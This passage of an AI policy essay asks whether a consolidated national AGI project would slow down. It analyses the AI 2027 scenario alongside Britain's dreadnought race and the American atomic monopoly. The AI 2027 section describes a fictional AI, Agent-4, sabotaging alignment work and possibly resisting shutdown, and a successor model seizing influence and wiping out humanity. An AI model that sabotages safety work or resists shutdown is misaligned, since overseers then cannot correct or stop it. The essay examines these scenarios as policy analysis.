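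Players have little at stake in a game, which could bias the results in either direction. They may be more willing to pause than they would be in reality because they won't lose their careers if China catches up, or more willing to race because they won't die if the AI escapes. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so there is no obvious way to correct for the bias.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

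*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, draws on the group's tabletop games. It is a chain of reasoned guesses rather than data, but it is the most detailed account of how a government might merge American labs to make up for a delay.

By September 2027 in the story, the fictional American company OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that makes progress in AI algorithms about 50 times faster. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment work, but no proof. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the press, the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

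The story then splits into two versions. In both, the committee has the same evidence, the same lead and the same angry public. It votes 6–4 to continue in one version and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference that two members changing sides would account for.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The committee keeps Agent-4 in use | The committee slows down, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a weaker but more transparent model, Safer-1 |
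| November 2027 | The lead grows to three months, and the president turns down a Chinese offer of a pause | The president merges OpenBrain's main American competitors into it |
| December 2027 | OpenBrain reaches superintelligence | The lead over DeepCent has gone |
| January 2028 | Agent-5 gains influence across the government | OpenBrain has an aligned model, Safer-2, about as capable as Agent-4 was in October |
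| April 2028 | Agent-5 is far beyond human experts | OpenBrain reaches superintelligence |
| Result | AI wipes out humanity in 2030 | People remain in control |

The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, as the continuation that seemed most plausible. It then wrote the slowdown ending by looking for the most likely route from the same vote to a future in which people keep control. The group thinks slowing down was the better choice but says the slowdown ending "is not a recommendation".

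Before the merger, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent has 10%. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to effectively close the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and have most of their computers sold to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share to 50%, five times DeepCent's. American companies together hold about 70%, but *AI 2027* assumes that the remaining 20% is too scattered, or too badly needed elsewhere, to move.

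The story's dates are roughly consistent with the lost lead. OpenBrain needs about three months, from October to January, to get back to Agent-4's level. If DeepCent had kept its speed, OpenBrain's two-month lead would have become a one-month deficit. But American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25%. If that lasted the whole three months, DeepCent would make 2.25 months of progress and end up about level with OpenBrain, as it does in the story. The whole detour delays superintelligence by four months compared with the race ending.

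But the committee slows down before the merger. OpenBrain spends its lead in October, while its American competitors are still independent, and the president merges the companies in November to win the lead back. The merged project still does useful safety work. Hundreds of alignment researchers join it, and within about a month they help turn the misaligned Safer-1 into the aligned Safer-2.

The project never slows down again, however. By February 2028 its AI makes research 200 times faster, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's. The president chooses a strategy summed up as "We win, they lose" over a deal with China. In April some people beg for more time to check whether the first superintelligent model is aligned. The project refuses because DeepCent is close behind, although the project still has far more computing power. The model has passed its tests by then, as supporters of a merger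 could point out, but AIs wrote most of those tests, and the alignment team knows it will get only one chance.

### What the delay depends on

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), a post by the AI Futures Project, recommends testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer's difficulties are the policy's weak points. *AI 2027* is useful for finding such weak points because its slowdown succeeds only if several separate things go right.

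For the leaders to slow down, OpenBrain has to catch Agent-4 misbehaving, and the AI Futures Project thinks it very plausible that a real company would not. The public also has to hear about it, since public pressure helps decide the vote, and in the story it does because an employee leaks a memo. The government has already wiretapped OpenBrain's staff to catch spies by then, and a merged project under military-grade security would probably leak less. Better protection against China could therefore remove one of the reasons the leaders slowed down.

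Agent-4 then has to let OpenBrain switch it off. It handles the company's cybersecurity and is better at AI research than any human, so it might resist.

The alignment work also has to succeed quickly. Making the model's reasoning readable slows AI research, from the 70-fold speedup Agent-4 could provide to an initial 20-fold speedup with Safer-1. OpenBrain can accept this because the researchers find a working training method by January. If they had needed six months, DeepCent, still slowed by a quarter, would have been two and a half months ahead unless OpenBrain's extra computers made up the difference.

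The other American companies have to cooperate as well. In *AI 2027*, their leaders accept token payments for their computing power and don't sue, in return for places in the new project. They agree partly because they trust OpenBrain's safety record less than OpenBrain does. *AI 2027* concedes that seizing the companies' data centres would be a political and legal nightmare, and a court case of several months would have outlasted the lead.

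Finally, China has to hold back. It fears that the United States will build an insurmountable lead and considers war if it can't get a mutual slowdown, but it does not attack. If each of these six conditions independently had a 70% chance of being met, all six would be met only about 12% of the time. The 70% is invented, but a plan with this many necessary steps can fail even when each step is likely to succeed.

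*AI 2027* also leaves out most of the problem that a merger is supposed to solve. OpenBrain dominates the American race, so the argument against slowing down is mostly about DeepCent, not domestic competitors. The real American labs were often only weeks apart in 2026. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* corrects this with a scenario in which two American companies are each one month behind OpenBrain. If OpenBrain paused for three months and they kept going, it would fall two months behind both. The government would have to merge the companies, or make them all stop, before the vote rather than a month after it.

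The new scenario also revisits Agent-4's shutdown. A reader on LessWrong praised it for examining another assumption, that the US government acts competently. In *AI 2027*, the president negotiates with five rival companies, closes their AGI projects and brings their leaders into a new command structure within about a month of the vote.

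## Britain's Dreadnought decision and the naval race with Germany

The British navy before the First World War resembled the project that a merger of the American AI labs would create. It was a single national organisation with no domestic competitor and was well ahead of every foreign navy. In 1905 Britain began building HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made the rest of the British fleet obsolete. A new government then cut construction for three years, while Germany built faster. Britain's leaders made both choices with real money and their country's security at stake, conditions that a war game cannot reproduce.

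### Britain's lead before 1905

From 1889 Britain followed a "two-power standard", which meant keeping a navy at least as strong as the next two largest combined. Britain had France and Russia in mind, but by 1905 neither was much of a threat at sea. Stevenson (2016), in *Before 1914*, describes how the French navy declined from 1902 and how Japan destroyed most of Russia's Pacific and Baltic fleets in 1904–05.

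Germany was a newer challenger. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran its naval office, had gotten naval laws passed in 1898 and 1900 that were meant to give Germany two capital ships (battleships and other very large warships) for every three of Britain's. He hoped a fleet that size would make Britain treat Germany as an equal and grant it concessions.

Seligmann (2016), in *The Anglo-German Naval Race, 1898–1914*, explains that Tirpitz thought Germany could afford a naval race with Britain if the two countries competed only in the number of battleships. Britain had to scatter its ships around the world, while Germany could keep its own in the North Sea and make them smaller and cheaper. Battleship design had changed little since 1894, so he also expected costs to stay predictable.

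Admiral Sir John Fisher became First Sea Lord, the professional head of the British navy, in October 1904. The government chose him because he was willing to cut spending. He had already sketched a new kind of battleship, and he quickly set up a committee to settle the details.

### What HMS *Dreadnought* changed

A typical battleship of the time had four 12-inch guns and many smaller ones. Gunners corrected their aim by watching where shells splashed around the target, and The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* notes that the smaller guns could make it harder to hit it with the larger ones. *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns and no medium-sized ones. It could fire eight of the ten to one side, twice as many heavy guns as its contemporaries could.

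*Dreadnought* was also the first battleship with steam turbines. According to *Pre-war Battleship Design*, in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, older battleships typically reached 15 to 18 knots and risked breaking down if they kept up full speed for long. The new ship could cruise at almost 21 knots, so its captain could usually decide whether to fight and at what range.

Portsmouth Dockyard built HMS *Dreadnought* between October 1905 and December 1906. A large warship normally took two years, but the dockyard saved time by using guns and turrets made for other ships. Ross's *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* recounts that Sir William White, a former chief designer for the navy, complained in 1906 that nobody could repeat this pace and that the official cost figure was far too low.

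*Dreadnought* cost 16% more than the battleship before it, according to official figures. *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a naval yearbook, rated it equal to two or three ordinary battleships. It therefore reduced the value of every older battleship, and Britain owned more of those than any other country.

Suppose Britain had 40 old battleships and Germany had 20. Germany would need 20 more old ships to draw level, or ten new ones if each new ship was worth two old ones. If a new ship cost 16% more than an old one, ten new ships would cost about 42% less than 20 old ones. But the price of a German battleship rose by much more than 16%, from 24 million marks for a class launched in 1902–03 to 45 million for the last class ready by the start of the war. At that price, ten new ships would cost almost as much as 20 old ones. Whether *Dreadnought* made it easier for Germany to catch up therefore depended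 on what Germany paid for new ships, as well as on how many old ones Britain had.

### Whether Britain threw its lead away

Before Fisher, British naval leaders were usually wary of radical new designs. In the 1880s the navy's chief designer, Nathaniel Barnaby, preferred to let other countries innovate first. Britain had invested the most in its existing fleet, so it would lose the most if that fleet became obsolete. It also had the largest shipbuilding industry, so it could respond quickly to anything a rival built.

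The historian John Brooks thinks Fisher should have kept to that policy. In a 2007 article that Ross summarises, Brooks argues that *Dreadnought* needlessly encouraged the rivalry Britain wanted to avoid, because Germany had to respond to it. In his view, another gradual improvement on the older type would have left Britain just as secure and delayed the next round of building.

Fisher's defenders reply that the change was coming anyway. The Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a plan for a battleship with twelve 12-inch guns in 1903, and an American naval officer proposed one with twelve 11-inch guns the same year. In 1905 Japan began the *Satsuma*, which was meant to have twelve 12-inch guns. The United States was planning the *South Carolina*, with eight. If a rival had finished such a ship first, Britain's old fleet would still have lost its value, and Britain would have been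 behind in the new type.

These plans gave Britain a good reason to have a design ready, but a weaker reason to build first. Japan ran short of 12-inch guns and gave the *Satsuma* only four, plus twelve 10-inch guns. The Americans began the *South Carolina* in December 1906 and did not finish it until early 1910. If Britain had waited until the Americans started and then taken the usual two years, it would still have finished more than a year before them. Fisher could not have known in 1905 how slowly the Americans would build, but he knew how fast British shipyards were.

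He also had a reason to move first that didn't depend on foreign plans. He believed in "plunging", or making each new class of ship much better than the last. Britain could replace its obsolete ships faster than anyone else, so he thought rapid change would hurt its rivals more. In 1911 he wrote to Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy: "You get a great lead, and a stern chase to pick up is Hell!" He wanted to wait until rivals had committed to a design, then build something 50% better.

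Seligmann thinks plunging worked. Between *Dreadnought* and the *Queen Elizabeth* class eight years later, British battleships became almost 80% heavier. The German navy's budget rose by 105% between 1905 and 1914, compared with 32% for Britain's over nearly the same period, and Germany lacked the tax revenue to keep up. Germany also had to dredge its shallow harbours to fit the larger ships.

But Seligmann also thinks Britain would probably have won a race in ship numbers alone, as it had against France and Russia. If so, its leaders could have held back on new technology without losing their lead. Instead they used their superior industry to set a pace that Germany could not afford.

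### What historians think Fisher wanted

Arthur Marder, whose five-volume history appeared between 1961 and 1970, treated *Dreadnought* as part of the navy's transformation to meet the German threat. In his account, Fisher took over a navy that lacked direction and modernised it in time for war.

From the late 1970s, a group of revisionist historians challenged this account. Jon Sumida argued that Fisher was mainly looking for a cheaper way to protect all of Britain's interests, because the country could no longer afford enough modern ships of every type. Nicholas Lambert added that Fisher wanted submarines and torpedo boats to defend the British coast, while fast, heavily armed battlecruisers protected the empire and its trade. These vessels would replace three kinds of ship that Britain could no longer afford to keep building. Both historians argued that France and Russia mattered more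 to Fisher's plans than Germany did.

If the revisionists are right, *Dreadnought* was an odd ship for Fisher to promote. Ross, who largely accepts their view, suggests that Fisher saw it as a step towards the battlecruiser. It would prove that turbines and guns of a single size worked, and he could build it quickly in a dockyard he knew well. But *Dreadnought* was ready about two years before the first battlecruiser, so the navy had to order its next ships when only *Dreadnought* had been tested. In January 1906 a committee Fisher had chosen recommended building only ships of the *Dreadnought* type. On this account, he moved so fast that he committed Britain to the kind of ship he wanted to replace.

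More recent historians have challenged the revisionists. Seligmann and Morgan-Owen, in *Evolution or Revolution?*, describe a growing "post-revisionist" school that sees gradual change rather than revolution. In its view, large armoured ships remained central to Britain's defence, and submarines and radio added to the fleet's abilities without replacing it. Seligmann and Morgan-Owen object to basing a history of the whole navy on what Fisher said, because he adapted his message to his audience and never carried out many of his ideas.

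The two sides also disagree about evidence. In *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*, Seligmann accuses the revisionists of dismissing contrary documents as a smokescreen and claiming that officials destroyed the ones that would prove the revisionist case. Christopher Bell and Lambert have had a similar dispute over whether the navy was about to carry out Fisher's supposed revolution in July 1914. According to a summary by the International Churchill Society (2015), Bell accepts that important changes were under way but thinks the revisionists exaggerate.

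Historians still dispute whether Britain moved faster because it feared a rival, as Marder argues, or largely to save money, as Sumida argues. The answer affects what the case shows about leaders. None of these historians describes a navy that considered holding back because the new technology was dangerous to its owner.

### Slowing down while Germany sped up

In 1905, Britain was far enough ahead that it could have stopped building battleships for a while. Ross thinks Fisher may have liked the idea, but gives several reasons why it did not happen. Fisher's political supporters would probably have objected. Shipyards needed steady orders to keep their workers and equipment, and Britain's whole strategy relied on the shipyards. The public was also unlikely to accept a pause. When the government dropped just one of the four large ships planned for 1906, there was an outcry in Parliament.

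The Liberal government that took office in December 1905 wanted to spend less on the navy and more on social programmes such as old-age pensions. France was now friendly and Russia had lost its fleet, so ministers thought it safe to build fewer ships. At the end of 1907 the Admiralty, which ran the navy, proposed just two ships for the following year.

In Germany, by contrast, Tirpitz decided in the autumn of 1905 to match the new British ships. The naval law of 1906 included the new types in a programme of three large ships a year, according to *The Making of a Naval Race*, by the historian Dirk Bönker, on 1914-1918-online. In March 1908 another law raised this to four a year for the next four years. The table compares Britain's yearly programmes with the rates set by the German laws.

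| Programme year | Britain | Germany | Britain's total lead in ships of the new types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1906 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1907 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1909 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

By the end of 1908 Britain had planned 12 ships of the new types and Germany ten. Britain still had many more old battleships, so it was in no immediate danger. But its lead in the new ships, which would matter most within a few years, had halved in one year.

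Tirpitz had chosen to match *Dreadnought* before the Liberals took office, so Britain's restraint did not cause all of Germany's increase. The cuts do show that a leader with a long lead may choose to slow down. The Liberals did so because they thought Britain's lead was secure, and in effect they used part of it to fund pensions rather than to improve safety.

### The scare of 1909

In the autumn of 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that Germany was building an extra battleship. A shipyard in Danzig had in fact asked for an early contract to avoid laying off workers. British officials suspected that Germany was secretly building faster, while many Germans feared that the British would attack their fleet without warning.

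The Admiralty now asked for at least six new battleships. David Lloyd George, the finance minister, and Churchill, then in charge of trade, resisted because of the cost. Conservatives, arms manufacturers and the Navy League, a pressure group, wanted eight, and a Conservative politician supplied the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait!" In February 1909 the cabinet agreed to start four ships that year and four more by the spring of 1910 if they proved necessary, and Britain built all eight.

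After trying to slow down for about three years, Britain began the largest programme of the race, partly because officials had misread a German shipyard's attempt to keep its workers. The mistake resembles the American fear of a Soviet missile lead in the late 1950s, though Germany really had passed a law to build more ships. Battleships took years to build in yards that foreign visitors could see, and British officials still miscounted them. A government watching a secret AI project would find it even harder to know whether its rival had sped up.

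Britain also had to pay for the eight ships. Lloyd George raised taxes in his "People's Budget", which became law in April 1910 after a constitutional crisis and an election. Bönker notes that this showed Britain was prepared to find whatever money it needed to stay ahead. Germany's government could not easily raise more because of political obstacles to new taxes.

### Why the two countries could not agree on limits

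At the 1907 Hague peace conference, Britain proposed a freeze on warship building. Stevenson observes that the freeze would have favoured Britain, and that if the proposal failed, the British at least hoped to blame Germany for the next round of building. No other country supported the proposal. President Theodore Roosevelt was worried about Japan, and the conference only recommended further study.

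Britain was ready to freeze the number of ships, where it was ahead, but was much less willing to limit their size, which it was driving up. Before the conference, Fisher had his head of intelligence write a 15-page rebuttal of the idea of limiting size. When Tirpitz asked informally in 1908 whether Britain would agree to limit the size of ships and guns, Fisher replied, "Tell him I'll see him d—d first". Germany hoped for a limit on size, which would have relieved it of the rising costs that Fisher wanted it to bear.

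Maurer (1997), in *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I*, attributes the failure of arms control to the countries' conflicting aims. Britain wanted to remove the German naval threat, while Germany wanted a powerful fleet, so an agreement that satisfied one would have defeated the other's purpose.

In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to explore a deal. Germany offered to accept British superiority at sea if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war that Germany had not clearly started. Britain refused because it was already ahead at sea and saw little to gain. Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance. Germany's chancellor wanted better relations with Britain, but Tirpitz could block any agreement he disliked.

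Seligmann describes how another planned German naval law upset an attempt at restraint by Churchill, who now ran the Admiralty and was preparing to cut its budget. Churchill had expected a few more German battleships, but not the 15,000 additional officers and men who would keep about four-fifths of the German navy ready for war all year. He dropped the cuts and found ways to keep more British ships ready in home waters.

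The German navy then failed to recruit enough engineers and other specialists. British intelligence noticed the shortage, and Churchill scaled back his planned increases for 1914–15 because Germany would have three fewer ships ready than he had expected.

Churchill's 1913 proposal for a "naval holiday", a year without new construction, also failed. It suited Britain, but not Germany, France or Russia. Bönker dismisses such talk as propaganda. But Stevenson notes that Britain and Germany were by then tacitly accepting a ratio of three British capital ships to two German ones.

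This happened mainly because Germany could no longer afford the race. After the 1911 crisis over Morocco, its government gave priority to the army, and its shipbuilding fell from four capital ships a year to two. Britain's last three programmes before the war included 14 ships, against four for Germany. When the war began in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service and Germany had 17, according to 1914-1918-online. Counting ships still under construction, Bönker puts the totals at 45 and 26.

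Argentina and Chile had agreed to limit their navies in similar circumstances. By 1902 both were running short of money, and Britain mediated a deal in which they stopped ordering capital ships and reduced their fleets. Both imported their warships, so they had to pay in foreign currency and had no large naval shipbuilding industry demanding more orders. In Britain and Germany, shipbuilders, newspapers and politicians all had an interest in continuing the race.

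### The battlecruisers lost at Jutland

In June 1914 Churchill compared the ships in the latest British and German programmes by the weight of shells they could fire at once. The British ships could fire 215,000 pounds, nearly four times the German ships' 55,120. Admiral Sir John Jellicoe compared the fleets by the weight of their ships and warned that it was "highly dangerous" to assume British ships were superior or even equal. The disagreement resembles the one over how far Chinese AI models trail American ones, since in both cases the size of the lead depends on what people measure.

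The British and German fleets met at Jutland, off the coast of Denmark, on 31 May 1916. Britain had 37 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers there, and Germany had 21. Three British battlecruisers, *Indefatigable*, *Queen Mary* and *Invincible*, blew up, killing more than 3,300 men.

The way crews handled ammunition was probably a major cause. To fire faster, they had stacked explosive propellant outside the magazines, the armoured rooms meant to hold it, and left protective doors open. A fire in a gun turret could then spread to the magazine and destroy the ship. Thin armour and unstable British propellant may also have contributed. A German shell started a turret fire on the flagship, *Lion*, but the crew flooded the magazine in time.

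Historians disagree about whether the navy's plans encouraged this emphasis on speed. Sumida believes the navy secretly adopted a plan in 1912 to defeat the Germans with a short burst of rapid fire at medium range. Seligmann and Morgan-Owen reject this, citing Stephen McLaughlin's argument that the navy was buying ships suited to longer battles and Brooks's finding that its wartime gunnery exercises favoured fighting at long range. If Sumida is right, the unsafe handling fitted the navy's own plan; otherwise, crews may have developed the habit without one.

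In either case, having a larger fleet under a single command did not make the crews careful. Neither Churchill's comparison nor Jellicoe's took account of how the crews stored propellant. British battlecruisers built since 1909, including *Queen Mary*, compared well with German ones even on Jellicoe's more cautious measure. A national AI project could similarly lead on every benchmark while its staff skipped safety checks to work faster, and its director might not find out until something went wrong.

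The comparison has limits because the crews at Jutland were under fire, and each minute they saved could help them destroy an enemy who was trying to kill them. AI researchers would have more time to think, though they might feel similar pressure if they believed China was about to overtake them.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The most important difference is that battleships could not escape human control. Slowing construction saved Britain money but did not make its existing ships any safer, and nobody asked Fisher to give up part of his lead to avoid a disaster that his own ships might cause. The leaders of an AI project would have that reason to slow down, so a forecast based on Britain's behaviour may overestimate how likely they are to race. Britain is also a single case, chosen because it is well known, and leaders elsewhere may have acted differently.

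Fisher's argument for plunging, however, could appeal to the head of a merged AI project. If AI progress depends on more and more computing power, where the United States is far ahead, an American official could argue that moving faster would exhaust China, just as larger battleships exhausted Germany. This argument would become more attractive as the project's advantage in computing power grew, so a merger would give its leaders a stronger argument for speeding up as well as more freedom to pause.

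Britain also had time to recover from a mistake. After its lead in new ships halved in 1908, it ordered eight more and had recovered within a year or two, because it could outbuild Germany and Germany published its plans years in advance. America's computing power might let a merged project recover similarly if AI kept improving at its present pace. But in an intelligence explosion, a rival that drew level could pull far ahead within months. Theft would also matter more, because China could start running a stolen AI model almost at once on chips it already had, while a country that stole the plans for a battleship still needed two years to build it.

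## The American atomic monopoly and the hydrogen bomb decision

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the closest precedent for a consolidated AGI project. One government agency ran it, it had no American competitor, and it put the United States four years ahead of the Soviet Union. Some of the scientists who built the bomb feared what it would do to everyone, and between 1944 and 1952 they asked their government several times to hold back.

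### How the project outlived its first purpose

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the cost of the American programme up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, more than 99% of it spent in the last three years. At its peak in June 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people, or almost one in every thousand Americans. It had effectively absorbed the British programme, and Ord thinks the Americans would very probably not have finished a bomb during the war without British help. But the merger also brought in Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union detailed bomb designs, which shortened the American lead.

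Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. Germany had dropped its effort in 1942. In November 1944 American intelligence officers searched the papers of German physicists in newly captured Strasbourg and found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was then working at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, quotes him as saying that once he learned Germany had given up on building a bomb, he felt his presence was no longer justified. He resigned before Christmas. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave for moral reasons.

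Los Alamos sped up after Germany surrendered. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never tried harder to save time than between the surrender and the bombing of Hiroshima. Richard Feynman, a physicist who stayed, said many years later that he had never reconsidered his reasons for working on the bomb once Germany was beaten.

Ord suggests that some of the American scientists might have stopped if they had learned in 1942 that Germany had given up. The response in 1944 makes that doubtful, though it wasn't a fair test, because the war with Japan gave people a new reason to continue and the authorities did not let Rotblat tell his colleagues why he was leaving. According to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash peace movement, security officers had compiled a thick file accusing him of spying.

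Germany may never have been the main concern of General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* his "disagreeable shock" in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Rotblat published the story four decades later, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start.

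This history counts against the idea that a national project would slow down once it was comfortably ahead. An AGI project founded to beat China might find a new reason to hurry if China fell behind.

### The scientists who asked for restraint

In 1941 President Roosevelt reserved atomic policy for a small committee, and his adviser Vannevar Bush told the scientists to leave the subject alone. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, nevertheless reached Roosevelt in 1944. He hoped to prevent an arms race by telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it. According to Ord, Roosevelt was persuaded and sent Bohr to Winston Churchill, who rejected the plan out of hand. In hindsight the plan carried little risk, because Soviet spies were already sending home the main secrets.

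By the spring of 1945 the Interim Committee, led by Secretary of War Henry Stimson, was advising on how to use the bomb. On 1 June it recommended dropping one on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead. The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control, and that the United States could expect to stay ahead for only a few years. The committee's scientific panel, which included Oppenheimer, considered possible demonstrations and reluctantly concluded that none would work.

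On 17 July, the day after the first successful test, Leo Szilard and 69 others on the project signed a petition asking President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender on clearly stated terms, and to weigh the danger of an arms race before deciding whether to use the bomb. Ord writes that the petition never reached Truman, and that Groves responded by firing many of the signers.

These scientists were mostly trying to influence the bomb's use, and few asked for a delay in building it. Their treatment still matters to the case for a merger, because supporters expect a project's staff to press its leaders to be careful. The Manhattan Project's staff did so, and its leaders were free to ignore and then remove them.

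But the money already spent created pressure to use the bomb. According to Szilard, James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason to drop a bomb. Congress could ask the same question of an AGI project that had paused.

### Checking whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The project did take one safety question very seriously. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth, and worried that the heat might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans and burn the whole planet. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. The physicists immediately did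 more calculations, found that Teller's worry depended on very cautious assumptions, and concluded that the reaction could not spread.

This is some of the best evidence in the project's favour. Its leaders listened to an alarming theory from one of their own staff, and Compton, at least, said the danger would have justified losing the race. But he never had to decide whether to stop work, because the calculations quickly seemed to settle the matter. The formal report on the question is dated August 1946, a year after the first test, and it recommended further study.

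Ord criticises how the scientists judged whether the bomb was safe to build. Secrecy ruled out external review, and the people making the judgement wanted their country to have the bomb. He would have appointed one group to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to study the problem independently. He also points out that in 1954 the scientists at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo test to release the energy of five million tons of TNT (five megatons), but it released three times as much. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. They understood such reactions much better in 1954 than in 1942, so Ord doubts that the earlier calculation deserved the confidence placed in it. His comparison shows that experts can miss something important, although a threefold error would have been harmless in 1942 if the margin of safety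 was much larger.

A pause would not have removed the danger either. If Teller had been right, a German test would have burned the atmosphere too. The Germans also worried about a runaway chain reaction. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, remembered that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not give him a final answer about it.

An AGI project could copy the 1942 approach for any question that a quick calculation would answer. Nobody knows of such a calculation for alignment, so a project that wanted the same degree of confidence might have to wait to get it.

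### Offering to give up the bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the United States. Ord cites estimates that spying saved the Soviets one to two years, so without it the American lead would have been five or six years. That is far longer than any lead measured between American and Chinese AI models.

Early in its atomic monopoly, the American government proposed to end it. A report by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, recommended in March 1946 that an international agency own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Countries would then have no legitimate reason to run such plants themselves, and inspectors would not have to guess a plant's purpose. Oppenheimer and the physicist Isidor Rabi had supplied the main ideas.

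Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. His plan added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy all atomic weapons first. A UN commission voted on the plan at the end of the year. Ten countries supported it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet support it went no further.

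The offer shows that a government with a long lead can seriously consider surrendering it. But the United States gave up nothing while it waited for an answer, and it tested two bombs in the Pacific during the negotiations. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) quotes a study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, which finds that radical plans for international control can win broad support, though this support can be "tenuous and cynical". They describe policy in those years as closer to muddling through than to grand strategy. In late 1949, some American scientists still wanted their government to be more flexible, and the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) printed a complaint from a members' committee that American negotiators were wrong to insist on their proposals on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

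### Custody of the bombs and the idea of preventive war

Congress also had to decide who would run the programme at home. An early bill would have given the armed forces a large role, and many of the project's scientists lobbied against it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over at the start of 1947 with Lilienthal as chairman. The AEC kept physical custody of the bombs. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the defence secretary asked Truman to hand them to the military. Truman refused, saying he did not want some lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop one. He transferred the first few bombs in 1951, during the Korean War and long before the weapons had electronic locks.

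Civilian control gave the president a real check on the use of the bombs, which supports the view that a government can restrain its own project. But declassified government figures show that civilian control did not slow production.

| Year | American atomic weapons | What happened that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1946 | 9 | Baruch presents his plan |
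| 1947 | 13 | The AEC takes over |
| 1948 | 50 | The Soviet Union blockades Berlin |
| 1949 | 170 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |
| 1950 | 299 | Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb |

The stockpile stayed small up to 1947 mostly because of neglect rather than restraint. Many of the scientists had gone home, and the reactors that made plutonium were wearing out. When Lilienthal inspected the stockpile in early 1947, he was shocked to find no assembled bomb ready for use. The government responded by increasing production, and the stockpile grew thirteenfold in the next two years.

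Some people wanted to exploit the monopoly by force. In January 1946 Groves wrote that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Truman never adopted such a policy. His advisers rejected preventive war in writing in April 1950, and Truman rejected it publicly that September, after his navy secretary called for it.

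Truman's restraint during the atomic monopoly is the strongest point in favour of trusting a government with a large lead. He held back partly for moral reasons and partly because of military weakness. A secret study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army might also have overrun western Europe in response. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to let a country destroy its enemy's nuclear forces before they can fire. If he is right, the leaders of an AGI project would lack one of Truman's reasons for holding back.

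### How long officials thought the lead would last

Officials expected the monopoly to last much longer than it did. Groves guessed that the Soviets might need 20 years. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought in 1948 that they could conceivably have a bomb by mid-1950, but mid-1953 was more likely. It repeated those dates in a memorandum of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test.

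The scientists' forecasts had been more accurate. Herbert York (1975) recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that most atomic scientists in 1945 had expected the Soviets to take four or five years to build a bomb. Many officials had forgotten this or never heard it, and they thought the Soviet Union was technologically backward.

For most of the monopoly, the American government believed its lead would last for years, and it had no domestic competitor. It used the time to build more bombs. When the lead ended sooner than expected, the first reaction at Los Alamos was to propose a six-day working week.

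### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

A more radical response to the Soviet test was to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use the heat of an atomic bomb to fuse atoms of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, a rarer form that ignites more easily. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make the explosion bigger, with no limit except the difficulty of delivering the bomb.

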